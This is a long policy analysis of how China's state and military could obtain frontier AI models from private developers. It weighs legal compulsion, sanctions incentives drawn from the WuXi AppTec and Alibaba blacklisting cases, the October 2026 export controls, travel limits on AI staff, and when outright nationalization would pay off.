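The command would probably start by offering a contract. The founder could turn it down, and the prison terms for refusing military orders would not apply outside wartime. But the April draft allowed a government to fine a company for refusing military procurement, and did not expressly limit this offense to mobilization. A local government might try to use such a clause. The founder could reply that the company had never accepted a military task, so it had no duty to supply anything.

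Requisition would be even harder, because the Standing Committee would have to decide on a mobilization or the country's top civilian and military leaders would have to declare an emergency. Neither is likely to do so just to obtain one model, because the news would frighten investors and foreign governments.

The command might then ask a PLA intelligence unit to make the request under the Intelligence Law. The Cyberspace Force unit linked to the visits to Zhipu might qualify. The unit would have to connect the model to intelligence work, which would be easy if it wanted to translate intercepted messages. The founder could offer to run the model on the company's own servers, which would give the unit the model's answers but not its weights, and argue that no further help was "necessary".

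The state might be able to use the Data Security Law to obtain a model's weights, because the law defines data broadly enough to include them. But only the police and state security can demand data under it, not the PLA. One of those agencies would have to take up the case, find a national security reason and go through a strict approval process. If the company still refused, the fine would be at most 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), and DeepSeek raised about 200,000 times that amount in its second funding round.

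Informal pressure is more likely to work than any of these. Developers need official cooperation to register public chatbots, list their shares and get computing power. An official could delay an approval without mentioning the model, so the founder would have no order to challenge. Informal pressure could also fail, because the agencies that grant these approvals have their own goals. A city government, for example, may not want to damage its best-known AI company for one PLA command. The command would then need support from senior Party leaders, whom few founders would refuse.

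A founder who gave in could still hand over an older or deliberately weakened version of the model. The PLA would have no public copy to compare it with and might need the developer's own engineers to identify what was missing.

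## Why private AI firms avoid military contracts

Selling to the PLA is usually a bad deal for a large private AI developer. The published contracts are small, and a company that takes them could lose American chips, foreign customers and investors. But no public record shows a frontier developer turning the PLA down for these reasons. The claim that developers stay away is inferred from their incentives and from what happened to companies that the US government accused of military ties.

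### Small contracts and large risks

A company gains from a military contract if

G + R > p × L

where G is the profit from the contract and anything it leads to, R is what refusing would cost the company at home, p is how much the contract raises the chance of American sanctions, and L is what those sanctions would cost.

The PLA's average AI contract with a private vendor is worth about $170,000. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a fifth of the contract is profit, or $34,000, and refusing it costs nothing. If sanctions would cost a large developer $100 million, accepting the contract is a mistake if it raises the chance of sanctions by more than about 1 in 3,000. For a small vendor that would lose only $200,000, the chance would have to rise by more than 17 percentage points. This difference helps explain why most of the PLA's private AI vendors are small. Those vendors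 also have good reason to think a contract is unlikely to bring sanctions, since McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of them are not under American sanctions.

A first contract can also lead to better-paid work by invitation, and registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation at home. These benefits matter to a young company with few customers. Many of the vendors emphasize products with both civilian and military uses on their websites, so they seem to see the PLA as a way to grow.

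Alibaba has much less need for military contracts. The AI contract values that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 total $535.5 million, about 1% of what Alibaba plans to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Developers can also get public support, such as Shanghai's computing vouchers, without doing military work. Some state awards count as grounds for putting the recipient on the Section 1260H list. Secret contracts may be large enough to make military work worthwhile, but outsiders don't know their size.

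### What WuXi AppTec lost

The best evidence of how a Section 1260H listing harms a company comes from WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company that the Pentagon listed in June 2026 and removed in November. WuXi had to show a judge that the listing was seriously hurting it, so it described its losses customer by customer.

WuXi's customers began asking about the designation within ten days. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, one American drug company soon paused all its dealings with WuXi and another paused every joint project. Two ended programs or moved them elsewhere, saying they needed to protect their government funding. A supplier stopped shipments. Over the following weeks, a longstanding customer cut WuXi off under a new company-wide policy, another canceled a project due to start on July 1, and an online marketplace for research services blocked purchases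 from WuXi unless the customer got a special exception.

The law required almost none of this. It barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with WuXi after June 30, but these customers were private companies. Many had federal contracts or grants and did not want to explain their supplier to an agency. Law firms were advising them to leave WuXi.

The documented losses came to millions of dollars a year, and the Pentagon's lawyers pointed out that WuXi's annual revenue was $6.7 billion. The judge replied that the losses were still growing. American customers provided about 70% of the company's revenue, or roughly $4.7 billion, so it could lose much more. Most of the evidence came from a WuXi executive and the company's expert witness, who both had an interest in describing the harm as severe. But the judge found the evidence convincing, and it included canceled projects, which are hard to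 fabricate.

An AI developer could lose its American customers faster than WuXi did, but it would probably have a better chance of winning them back. A company that uses a language model through the internet can often switch to a rival in days. Moving a drug program to another laboratory can mean repeating tests and filing new papers with regulators, so a customer that leaves rarely comes back. WuXi's customers also feared a new law on biotechnology companies, which could bar federal contractors from using WuXi's services in their government work. There is no exact equivalent for language models.

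### Alibaba's lobbyists and share price

Alibaba's clearest loss was its Washington lobbyists. The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026) reports that all of the company's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew their registrations within weeks so they could keep clients that are Pentagon contractors. Whether they left or Alibaba fired them, the company lost them when it most needed help with its designation. The October ruling on the lobbying rule lets the company hire lobbyists again.

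It is less clear how much business Alibaba has lost. The company told the court that the listing "casts a shadow over every U.S. relationship the company maintains", according to Stempel and Chiacu (2026). KIRO 7 reports that Alibaba also said it was losing backers in the United States. The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the label is choking off American capital and partners. These are claims in a lawsuit, and none of the three reports names a partner that left.

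Share prices give a rough independent measure.

| Company | Event in 2026 | Move in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec | Listing, June 9 | −3.7% |
| Alibaba | Listing, June 9 | −1.43% |
| RoboSense, sensors for cars | Listing, June 9 | −0.83% |
| BYD | Listing, June 9 | +0.40% |
| Baidu | Listing, June 9 | +0.52% |
| WuXi AppTec | Court order, August | +3% |
| WuXi AppTec | Removal, November 10 | About +6% |

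The June figures come from Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026), published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The article's figures show that Baidu and BYD rose, although Liu writes that the shares fell "across the board". The August figure comes from Yicai's *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US From Labeling Biotech Firm* (2026), and Zhang reported the November figure in Global Times while trading was still under way.

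The whole market was weak on June 9, so the listing may not explain all of Alibaba's fall, but investors may already have lowered their expectations in February, when the Pentagon briefly posted a similar list. Even so, WuXi, with most of its customers in the United States, moved much more than Alibaba or Baidu, which earn most of their money in China. Investors apparently did not expect the label alone to do much damage to a large Chinese AI company.

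The firms may worry more about the measures that could follow the listing. AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting* says that the listing could lead to harsher ones. The law already includes a ban on indirect Pentagon purchases, starting June 30, 2027. A source told Baptista and Chen that other listed technology companies fear the ban will remove Chinese products from American defense contractors' supply chains entirely. A contractor that had built Qwen into software for the Pentagon might then have to replace it, though it is less clear how the rule would treat a model downloaded for free.

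### Life after harsher sanctions

The Entity List can cut off American chips, but it has not stopped Chinese AI developers. After the US added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, the company turned to Huawei's chips, kept publishing models and now trades on a stock exchange. The restrictions clearly did not ruin Zhipu, though it might have grown faster with Nvidia's chips, by an amount nobody can measure.

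SenseTime, the facial-recognition company, had a similar experience when the Treasury banned American investment in it in December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, relaunched it without American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, close to its original target. Chinese state-backed funds were among the largest buyers. The company therefore lost some investors because of the ban and became more dependent on the state, at least for money.

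iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019 and still develops its own language model. All three companies sell mainly in China, which probably helped them. A developer with more foreign customers, or one that relied on foreign cloud providers for its computing, might not recover as easily.

### What the companies say

In Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), a spokesperson said that Alibaba was neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Baidu, BYD and WuXi also rejected their listings as baseless. Companies have an obvious interest in denying military ties, whether or not the denials are true.

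Alibaba's denial that it takes part in military-civil fusion was also safe to make in China. The state newspaper Global Times printed it alongside experts who called the list a farce, and the Chinese government retaliated for the listings, including with government procurement measures against 46 American companies. The denial is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba was keeping its distance from the PLA, though it would have been decent evidence if it had annoyed Beijing.

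Some parts of the denials can be checked. According to KIRO 7, Alibaba told the court that it has no military certification or license and no relationship with the state-assets agency SASAC. If investigators found a military certification or license in the name of Alibaba or a subsidiary, it would cast serious doubt on that statement. Even if the statement is accurate, Alibaba could have sold the PLA ordinary software or cloud services.

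Alibaba's explanation of its dealings with the industry ministry is more convincing. *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to fight its way off the Chinese military blacklist* (Cabili, 2026) quotes the company's filing: "A regulator is not an affiliate." Every large internet company in China has to deal with that ministry. But this explanation addresses only the Pentagon's published reasons for the listing, not the more serious allegations in the White House memo.

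WuXi's denial is the only one that a judge has compared with the Pentagon's evidence, and it mostly held up. WuXi had told AFP that it did not belong to any military or government body and did not "provide services" to the military. A subsidiary's laboratory work for a Novo Nordisk study at a PLA hospital came closest to contradicting this. WuXi's success shows that an interested company's denial can be more accurate than an official accusation, though it does not make Alibaba's denial true.

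None of these statements rules out military use of the companies' published models. Alibaba can truthfully deny working for the PLA while a PLA unit runs Qwen. License bans on military use, such as DeepSeek's earlier one, are weak evidence of a developer's attitude because the developer cannot enforce them against the PLA.

### iFlytek Digital's change of owners

A company that wants military business but also distance from the military can move that business into a separate firm. For example, the 2021 sale of iFlytek Digital left iFlytek's own executives as the owners of a PLA supplier.

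The sale separated iFlytek from iFlytek Digital on paper. iFlytek no longer had to describe iFlytek Digital as a subsidiary, so someone checking iFlytek's list of subsidiaries for PLA suppliers would have missed it. iFlytek Digital also appears in CSET's data as an independent private vendor, because CSET's researchers add a subsidiary's contracts to its parent's total only if the company reports the relationship.

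iFlytek's reasons for selling iFlytek Digital are not public. It may have wanted to hide its military work, the managers may have wanted the profits for themselves, or investors may have preferred a simpler parent company. The contracts in the data date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show whether iFlytek Digital worked for the PLA before the sale. Its accounts from 2019 to 2022 would help answer that question. If military sales were already large in 2020, concealment would be a more plausible motive.

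Frontier developers could also take military contracts through companies that belong to their founders and senior managers. A search of the PLA's contract records for DeepSeek or Zhipu should therefore include those companies as well as official subsidiaries.

### Two predictions about sanctions

The threat of sanctions might keep private companies away from the PLA, but a company that Washington has already sanctioned has less to lose. It may turn to the Chinese state for the money and customers it can no longer get abroad. In the formula, p falls to almost zero for such a company, so even a small contract becomes worthwhile.

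The lawsuits support the first prediction. Alibaba, WuXi, DJI and Hesai all went to court to get off the Section 1260H list, which suggests that they still want American business. According to Cabili, Alibaba spent months before its lawsuit giving the Pentagon evidence that it did not work with the PLA, but never got an answer. A company making that argument has a good reason to avoid new military contracts, because one could destroy its case if the Pentagon found out.

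Frontier developers do not appear in the published contract awards, which also fits the first prediction, but the small size of the contracts and the availability of integrators could explain this just as well. The drone maker Chengdu JOUAV is a partial counterexample, since it sells to the PLA despite reporting customers in 40 countries. Perhaps few of its sales are in countries that would follow the United States if it blacklisted the company.

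Zhipu appears to be the best case for the second prediction, but the evidence is inconclusive. A PLA unit asked for Zhipu's models in October 2024, before the Commerce Department sanctioned the company in January 2025, giving military work as its reason. People linked to a PLA cyber unit were still visiting Zhipu's headquarters in August 2026, but it is unclear from these visits whether the company became more willing to cooperate after the sanctions.

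iFlytek is just as ambiguous. By 2023, four years after its listing, a company that its executives owned was a leading PLA supplier. However, iFlytek had helped to organize a contest on military intelligence, so its contact with the military may not have depended on sanctions at all. And if iFlytek really had nothing left to lose, it would have had little reason to separate itself from a military supplier. Either the sale had some other purpose or the company still had customers and investors to protect.

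The predictions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different penalties. A company on the Section 1260H list can still buy American chips, attract foreign investors and hope to get off the list, so it has a lot to lose by taking military work. A company on the Entity List should be less cautious, because it has already lost much of that and has little chance of winning in court. So far this is a guess that fits a handful of cases.

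Researchers could test these predictions properly with CSET's procurement data. They could count each company's bids for PLA contracts in the two years before and after it went onto the Entity List, and compare the change with that of similar companies that stayed off it. A rise among the sanctioned companies would support the second prediction. But American officials tend to sanction companies whose military work is already growing, so researchers would have to allow for that.

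Deterrence also works only if staying away from the PLA keeps a company off the lists. John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China has said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the Party sensitive data, and he called for American exchanges to delist its shares more than a year before the Pentagon added the company to its list. If Washington treats every large Chinese technology company this way, refusing the PLA gives a developer little protection. The evidence from WuXi is mixed. The company briefed the Pentagon in August 2024 and stayed off the list published the following January, but it was on the next one, after Congress had broadened the criteria.

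### What dependence on Huawei changes

A developer that trains and runs its models on Nvidia chips can lose access to them if it works for the PLA. Once it has moved to Huawei chips, that threat matters much less, so L is smaller. Refusing may also hurt the developer more, which would raise R, because Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips for everyone and the state influences who gets domestic computing power. If Charles Sun is right that companies take military work partly to show loyalty, they would most need to show it under these conditions. A smaller L and a larger R both favor taking the contract.

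The threat to cut off a company's chips restrains it only until American officials carry it out. Chip sanctions can therefore make private developers more willing to help the PLA, which would also reduce Beijing's need to take them over.

But neither Huawei nor the government is known to have withheld chips from a developer for refusing military work. Huawei wants customers, and it quickly supported Moonshot's latest model, with no sign that the PLA had asked it to.

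Most developers also still want American hardware. If DeepSeek used shell companies to get restricted chips, as the US alleges, it valued them enough to take a serious legal risk, and openly working for the PLA would have endangered that supply. For developers that use both American and Huawei chips, the risk depends on how much of their training they could move to Huawei. They could accept a PLA contract more easily when Huawei had chips to spare than when they still needed Nvidia's for their next model.

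## What ownership would add to access

If the state owned DeepSeek, the company could no longer refuse a PLA contract for being too small or carrying too high a risk of sanctions. But the PLA might want more from a developer than its agreement to sell. For each of eight needs, the table compares what the fusion channels supply now, what the state could get while leaving the owners in charge of most of the business, and what would require formal nationalization.

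| Military need | Fusion channels now | Measure short of ownership | What only ownership adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of current models | Yes, if they are published | A contract for closed models | Almost nothing |
| Early use of unreleased models | No known case | A contract and a cleared team | Managers who cannot refuse |
| Denial of models to rivals | No | Export licenses and release reviews | Little |
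| Secrecy of research | No | Cleared teams, checks on papers | Secrecy across the whole company |
| Allocation of chips | No | State computing centers, steering of new chips | Power to move chips the company already has |
| Direction of research | Only for work the PLA pays for | Large contracts, a board seat | Power to drop commercial work |
| Vetted staff | Only at cleared suppliers | Clearances and travel approval | Power to hire and dismiss anyone |
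| Speed in a crisis | Fast for published models only | Stored copies and standby contracts | No bargaining over engineers' time |

Ownership adds least to the use of models and most to control over the rest of the company, including its chips, staff and commercial products.

### Using models before and after release

The PLA gets more from a published model than from a subscription to a better closed one. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that a closed Chinese model would keep the data inside China, but that its developer could still cut off the service.

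Even the claim that data stays in China may be too optimistic. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) relays a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's American model. If they did, a PLA unit using their online services could have unknowingly sent its questions to an American company. A unit running downloaded weights on an isolated network would not have this problem.

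The PLA could obtain a closed model through an ordinary software contract, under which the developer delivers the weights to an isolated network and updates them for a few years.

Unreleased models are harder to share because the developer is still changing them and a leak would be very damaging. One solution is a cleared team inside the company. Officials would vet perhaps a dozen engineers, who would work in a locked area with their own network. They would adapt an unfinished model to military tasks without telling their colleagues. Companies that do classified work for the PLA already need a secrecy clearance, so the state has most of the procedures it would need. There is no public record of such a team at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu, though a well-run one would leave little trace.

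A similar contract could prepare for a crisis by requiring the developer to put a copy of each new model on a sealed military server, which the PLA could open under agreed conditions. The state could requisition computers after a mobilization anyway, so ownership would save time mainly in the tense weeks before one. With stored copies, the PLA would already have the models and would need to bargain only for engineers to adapt them.

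### The October 2026 export controls

Beijing has gone furthest in building tools to keep AI from rivals. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), groups them under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on November 15. Since the announcement, exporters have had to register if they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or sell control of it to a foreign owner.

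The draft treats models differently depending on their training data and how advanced they are. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defense. A model that a developer had adapted for the PLA would probably fall under one of these bans.

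Other advanced models would need a license. According to the magazine 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a model is restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. But the controls exempt technology that is already public, which includes most of China's best-known models.

| Model | Parameters | Why the draft might cover it | Weights public? | Result |
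|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes, in its open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |

Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that companies releasing AI technology openly would get automatic licenses, in most cases as soon as they applied. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. A company would need a license to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but would automatically get one to run the model on its own cloud abroad.

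Early signs suggest that labs are still publishing model weights. On October 22, six days after registration began, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit.

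The draft therefore denies rivals very little today. An American laboratory can download Kimi, or query a closed model through a programming interface and train its own models on the answers. A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that this might not worry Beijing much, because few others have enough computing power to use the largest Chinese models in a threatening way, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models.

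The draft matters more as preparation, because developers now have to tell the government about some releases, and officials could later replace automatic approval with a real review. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang add that officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offenses.

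Legal scholars have suggested stricter rules. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source technology, but they would need a security assessment for frontier technology and would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone find software flaws or make biological or chemical weapons. Either proposal would let Beijing keep a dangerous model from rivals without owning its developer.

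The state can also stop a rival from buying the developer. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's state planning commission prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Beijing owned no controlling stake in Manus, and owning one would only have let it block the sale more quickly.

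The draft also exempts methods that researchers have published in academic papers, so keeping research secret would require other measures. The government could require developers to submit sensitive papers for review, but engineers also talk to friends at other companies and take what they know to new jobs. Using a team with security clearances can protect one project from such leaks. To protect a whole laboratory's methods, officials would have to decide what everyone there publishes and which parts of the company share results. They could do this by order, but they would then be running much of the research.

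### Travel limits on AI staff

For years China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended similar limits to private AI developers. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that some leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By late September the limits also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, and the authorities planned to add more people over time. The limits are not a complete travel ban. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

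A new regulation on entering and leaving China took effect on September 15. The Associated Press's *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) reports that officials can now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Immigration officials said the rules would not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel* (2026).

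The regulation is a doubtful legal basis for the wider limits, although Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026) treats it as one. The regulation covers people who have broken the rules, but the reported approval system covers engineers who have done nothing wrong, and it began months before the regulation. Officials probably rely instead on informal instructions to companies and their staff, which few people would want to challenge.

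These travel limits are the clearest recent case of Beijing getting a kind of control over private companies that it normally has over state-owned ones, without buying them. The limits help with secrecy because an engineer who stays in China is harder for an American company to recruit or question. But they do not give the PLA vetted staff, since an engineer with no passport may still be careless with files, dislike military work or be unsuitable for a clearance. The state can vet volunteers for a cleared team without owning the company, but only an owner could replace other employees who failed the checks.

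### Stakes, contracts and chips

A minority stake gives the state influence only if it comes with votes, a board seat or special rights. Nearly all of the state's stake in DeepSeek came with no vote. In 2021, by contrast, a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A state-appointed director could warn officials about an unreleased model or object to a foreign partner, but could not force the company to take a military contract with one vote in three. A state shareholder may also have different priorities from the PLA. China Mobile, for example, probably cares more about selling AI services to its customers.

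A large contract would be a more direct way to change what a developer works on. The PLA could pay for a separate group of researchers and the chips they use, with the results reserved for the military. It would have to offer far more than its usual contracts are worth, because the developer would be giving up researchers and chips that could be improving its main product. The contract would let the PLA direct one project, but only an owner could tell DeepSeek to drop its public chatbot and put all its researchers on military problems.

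Ownership might add the most in chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result, according to an account on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite. Liang also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The 5% figure implies much less computing power than the forecasters' estimate that China has about 12% of the *world's* AI computing power, and Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to stress how much was needed.

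Suppose Liang is right and five Chinese developers share China's chips equally, while the leading American developer has a fifth of America's. Each Chinese developer would then have one-twentieth as much computing power as the American leader. If all five pooled their chips, the joint project would have a quarter as much as the American leader.

The state could concentrate some computing power in one project without owning any of the companies. It could steer Huawei's new chips to one developer, or build a national computing center and let one project use most of it. It would be much harder to take the chips already in Alibaba's data centers, which also serve paying customers. Alibaba might rent out some of them, but it would not willingly close its cloud business to help a rival.

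### What a takeover would cost the PLA

A takeover could leave the PLA with a worse developer than the one it can buy from now. Many employees of AI startups accept long hours because they hope their shares will become valuable. According to 南风窗, Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. If the state took over the company before then, it could pay employees for their shares, but it would have trouble replacing the hope that the shares might be worth ten times as much in a few years.

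Travel limits would stop some researchers from going abroad after a takeover, but they could still move to another Chinese company or do the minimum at work. The limits may also lead younger people to leave sooner. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and emigrating early in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict. A takeover would give them another reason to go. The PLA would not notice the loss at first, because the people who built the current models would still be there.

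Measures short of ownership also have drawbacks. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter export controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and an automatic license or a travel form burdens a company much less than a new owner would. Officials can also relax these requirements if they do too much damage.

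Sanctions could hit the whole company instead of one military project, depending partly on who the new owner was. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes a US rule of September 2025 that automatically extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List or the military end-user list. Washington suspended the rule for a year that November. If it were in force when a listed state arms maker bought DeepSeek, all of DeepSeek would immediately fall under the restrictions. A purchase by a state investment fund on neither list would not trigger the rule, though US officials could still add DeepSeek by name.

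The PLA could limit this risk by putting its work into a separate joint company. Washington might sanction only that company and leave the developer's civilian business alone. It might instead sanction both, but the developer could argue that the two were separate. A nationalized developer would have a much weaker argument.

### When the answer changes

The value of a takeover depends on how much sooner it would give the PLA new models and how much it would slow down their developer. Suppose it would let the PLA use each new model L months earlier than it otherwise could, but would reduce the developer's rate of progress by a fraction s. After T months, the developer would be s × T months behind where it would have been. The PLA would have better models than without the takeover only while

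T < L ÷ s

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Situation | L | s | How long the PLA is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their best models | 2 months | 10% | 20 months |
| Developers keep them private and refuse to sell to the PLA | 12 months | 10% | 10 years |
| Developers keep them private but sell the PLA the weights at launch | 2 months | 10% | 20 months |
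| AI does most AI research | 2 months | 5% | 40 months |

#### The best models are published

This is close to the situation in late 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about two weeks after launching the model, so L would be two months if an owner could also have given the PLA the model six weeks before launch. The PLA would start with models two months newer. This advantage would shrink to nothing after 20 months, and from then on the PLA would have worse models than if it had left the company alone.

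Two months also matters little to a military that may need longer than that to adapt and test a model. Where two months did matter, as in finding software flaws, a contract with a security-cleared team would provide the same early access. The main thing Beijing lacks in this case is exclusive use, because rivals can download the same files, and it could get that with a rule restricting publication.

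#### The best models are kept private

If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba sold access to their best models instead of publishing the weights, the PLA would lose its easiest way to get those models. If the developers also refused to sell it the weights, it might wait a year for someone to publish a model as good, and a takeover would look much more attractive.

But the PLA needs only a copy of the model. A contract to deliver weights at launch would reduce L from twelve months to two, removing most of the benefit of ownership. If a developer refused, senior leaders could order it to hand over a copy. This would upset the founder, but it would do less harm than a takeover because the employees would keep their shares and the company would keep its customers. The developer would also have commercial reasons to guard the weights from rivals, so Beijing would have to do less to protect them.

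A reluctant developer might hand over a weakened model, delay every update and assign its worst engineers to the military team. If it kept refusing to cooperate, officials could replace its managers or put the company under state supervision, and either step would bring it close to formal nationalization. Beijing would have a reason to go that far only if developers were unwilling to cooperate as well as secretive, and there is little evidence yet that they are unwilling.

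#### AI does most AI research

If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, the same delay would matter far more. In the scenario *AI 2027*, research eventually runs 25 times as fast as before. At that pace, the two weeks between K3.1 Pro's launch and the publication of its weights would equal almost a year at the old speed, and the six months that a PLA supplier may be given to deliver a product would equal more than 12 years.

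This does not change the formula, although the answer changes for other reasons. Faster research makes early access more valuable, but it increases the disadvantage of a slower developer by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out.

The decisive period might be short. If a lead in AI could settle the balance of power within a year, Beijing would care much less about damage that outweighed the benefits only after 20 or 40 months. It would also have little time to negotiate contracts, replace uncooperative managers or find out that a developer had been hiding its best model.

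The other reason is that s might shrink or even become negative. Today a developer depends heavily on a few hundred people who could leave or stop trying. If AI did most of their work, losing their effort would matter less and the chips that ran the AI would matter more. A state that pooled five developers' chips might then speed up the leading project by more than the takeover slowed it down. With a negative s, the PLA would have better models from the start and the gap would keep growing.

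That result depends on pooling the chips successfully. Huawei and Nvidia chips run different software, and the five companies' data centers are in different places, so a joint project might get much less than five times the computing power of one developer. If the merger took a year to work, China could lose the race in the meantime. A government that expected this case would do better to build the shared computing center and the cleared teams while the companies were still private.

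Most of the other needs also change in this case. Officials could no longer allow open release, because a rival could use the published model to speed up its own research. Secrecy would have to cover the research methods as well as the weights, and anyone with access to either would need vetting. The state would also want to decide how to divide chips between research and paying customers. A government that made all these decisions would have full legal control of the developer, whether or not it bought the shares.
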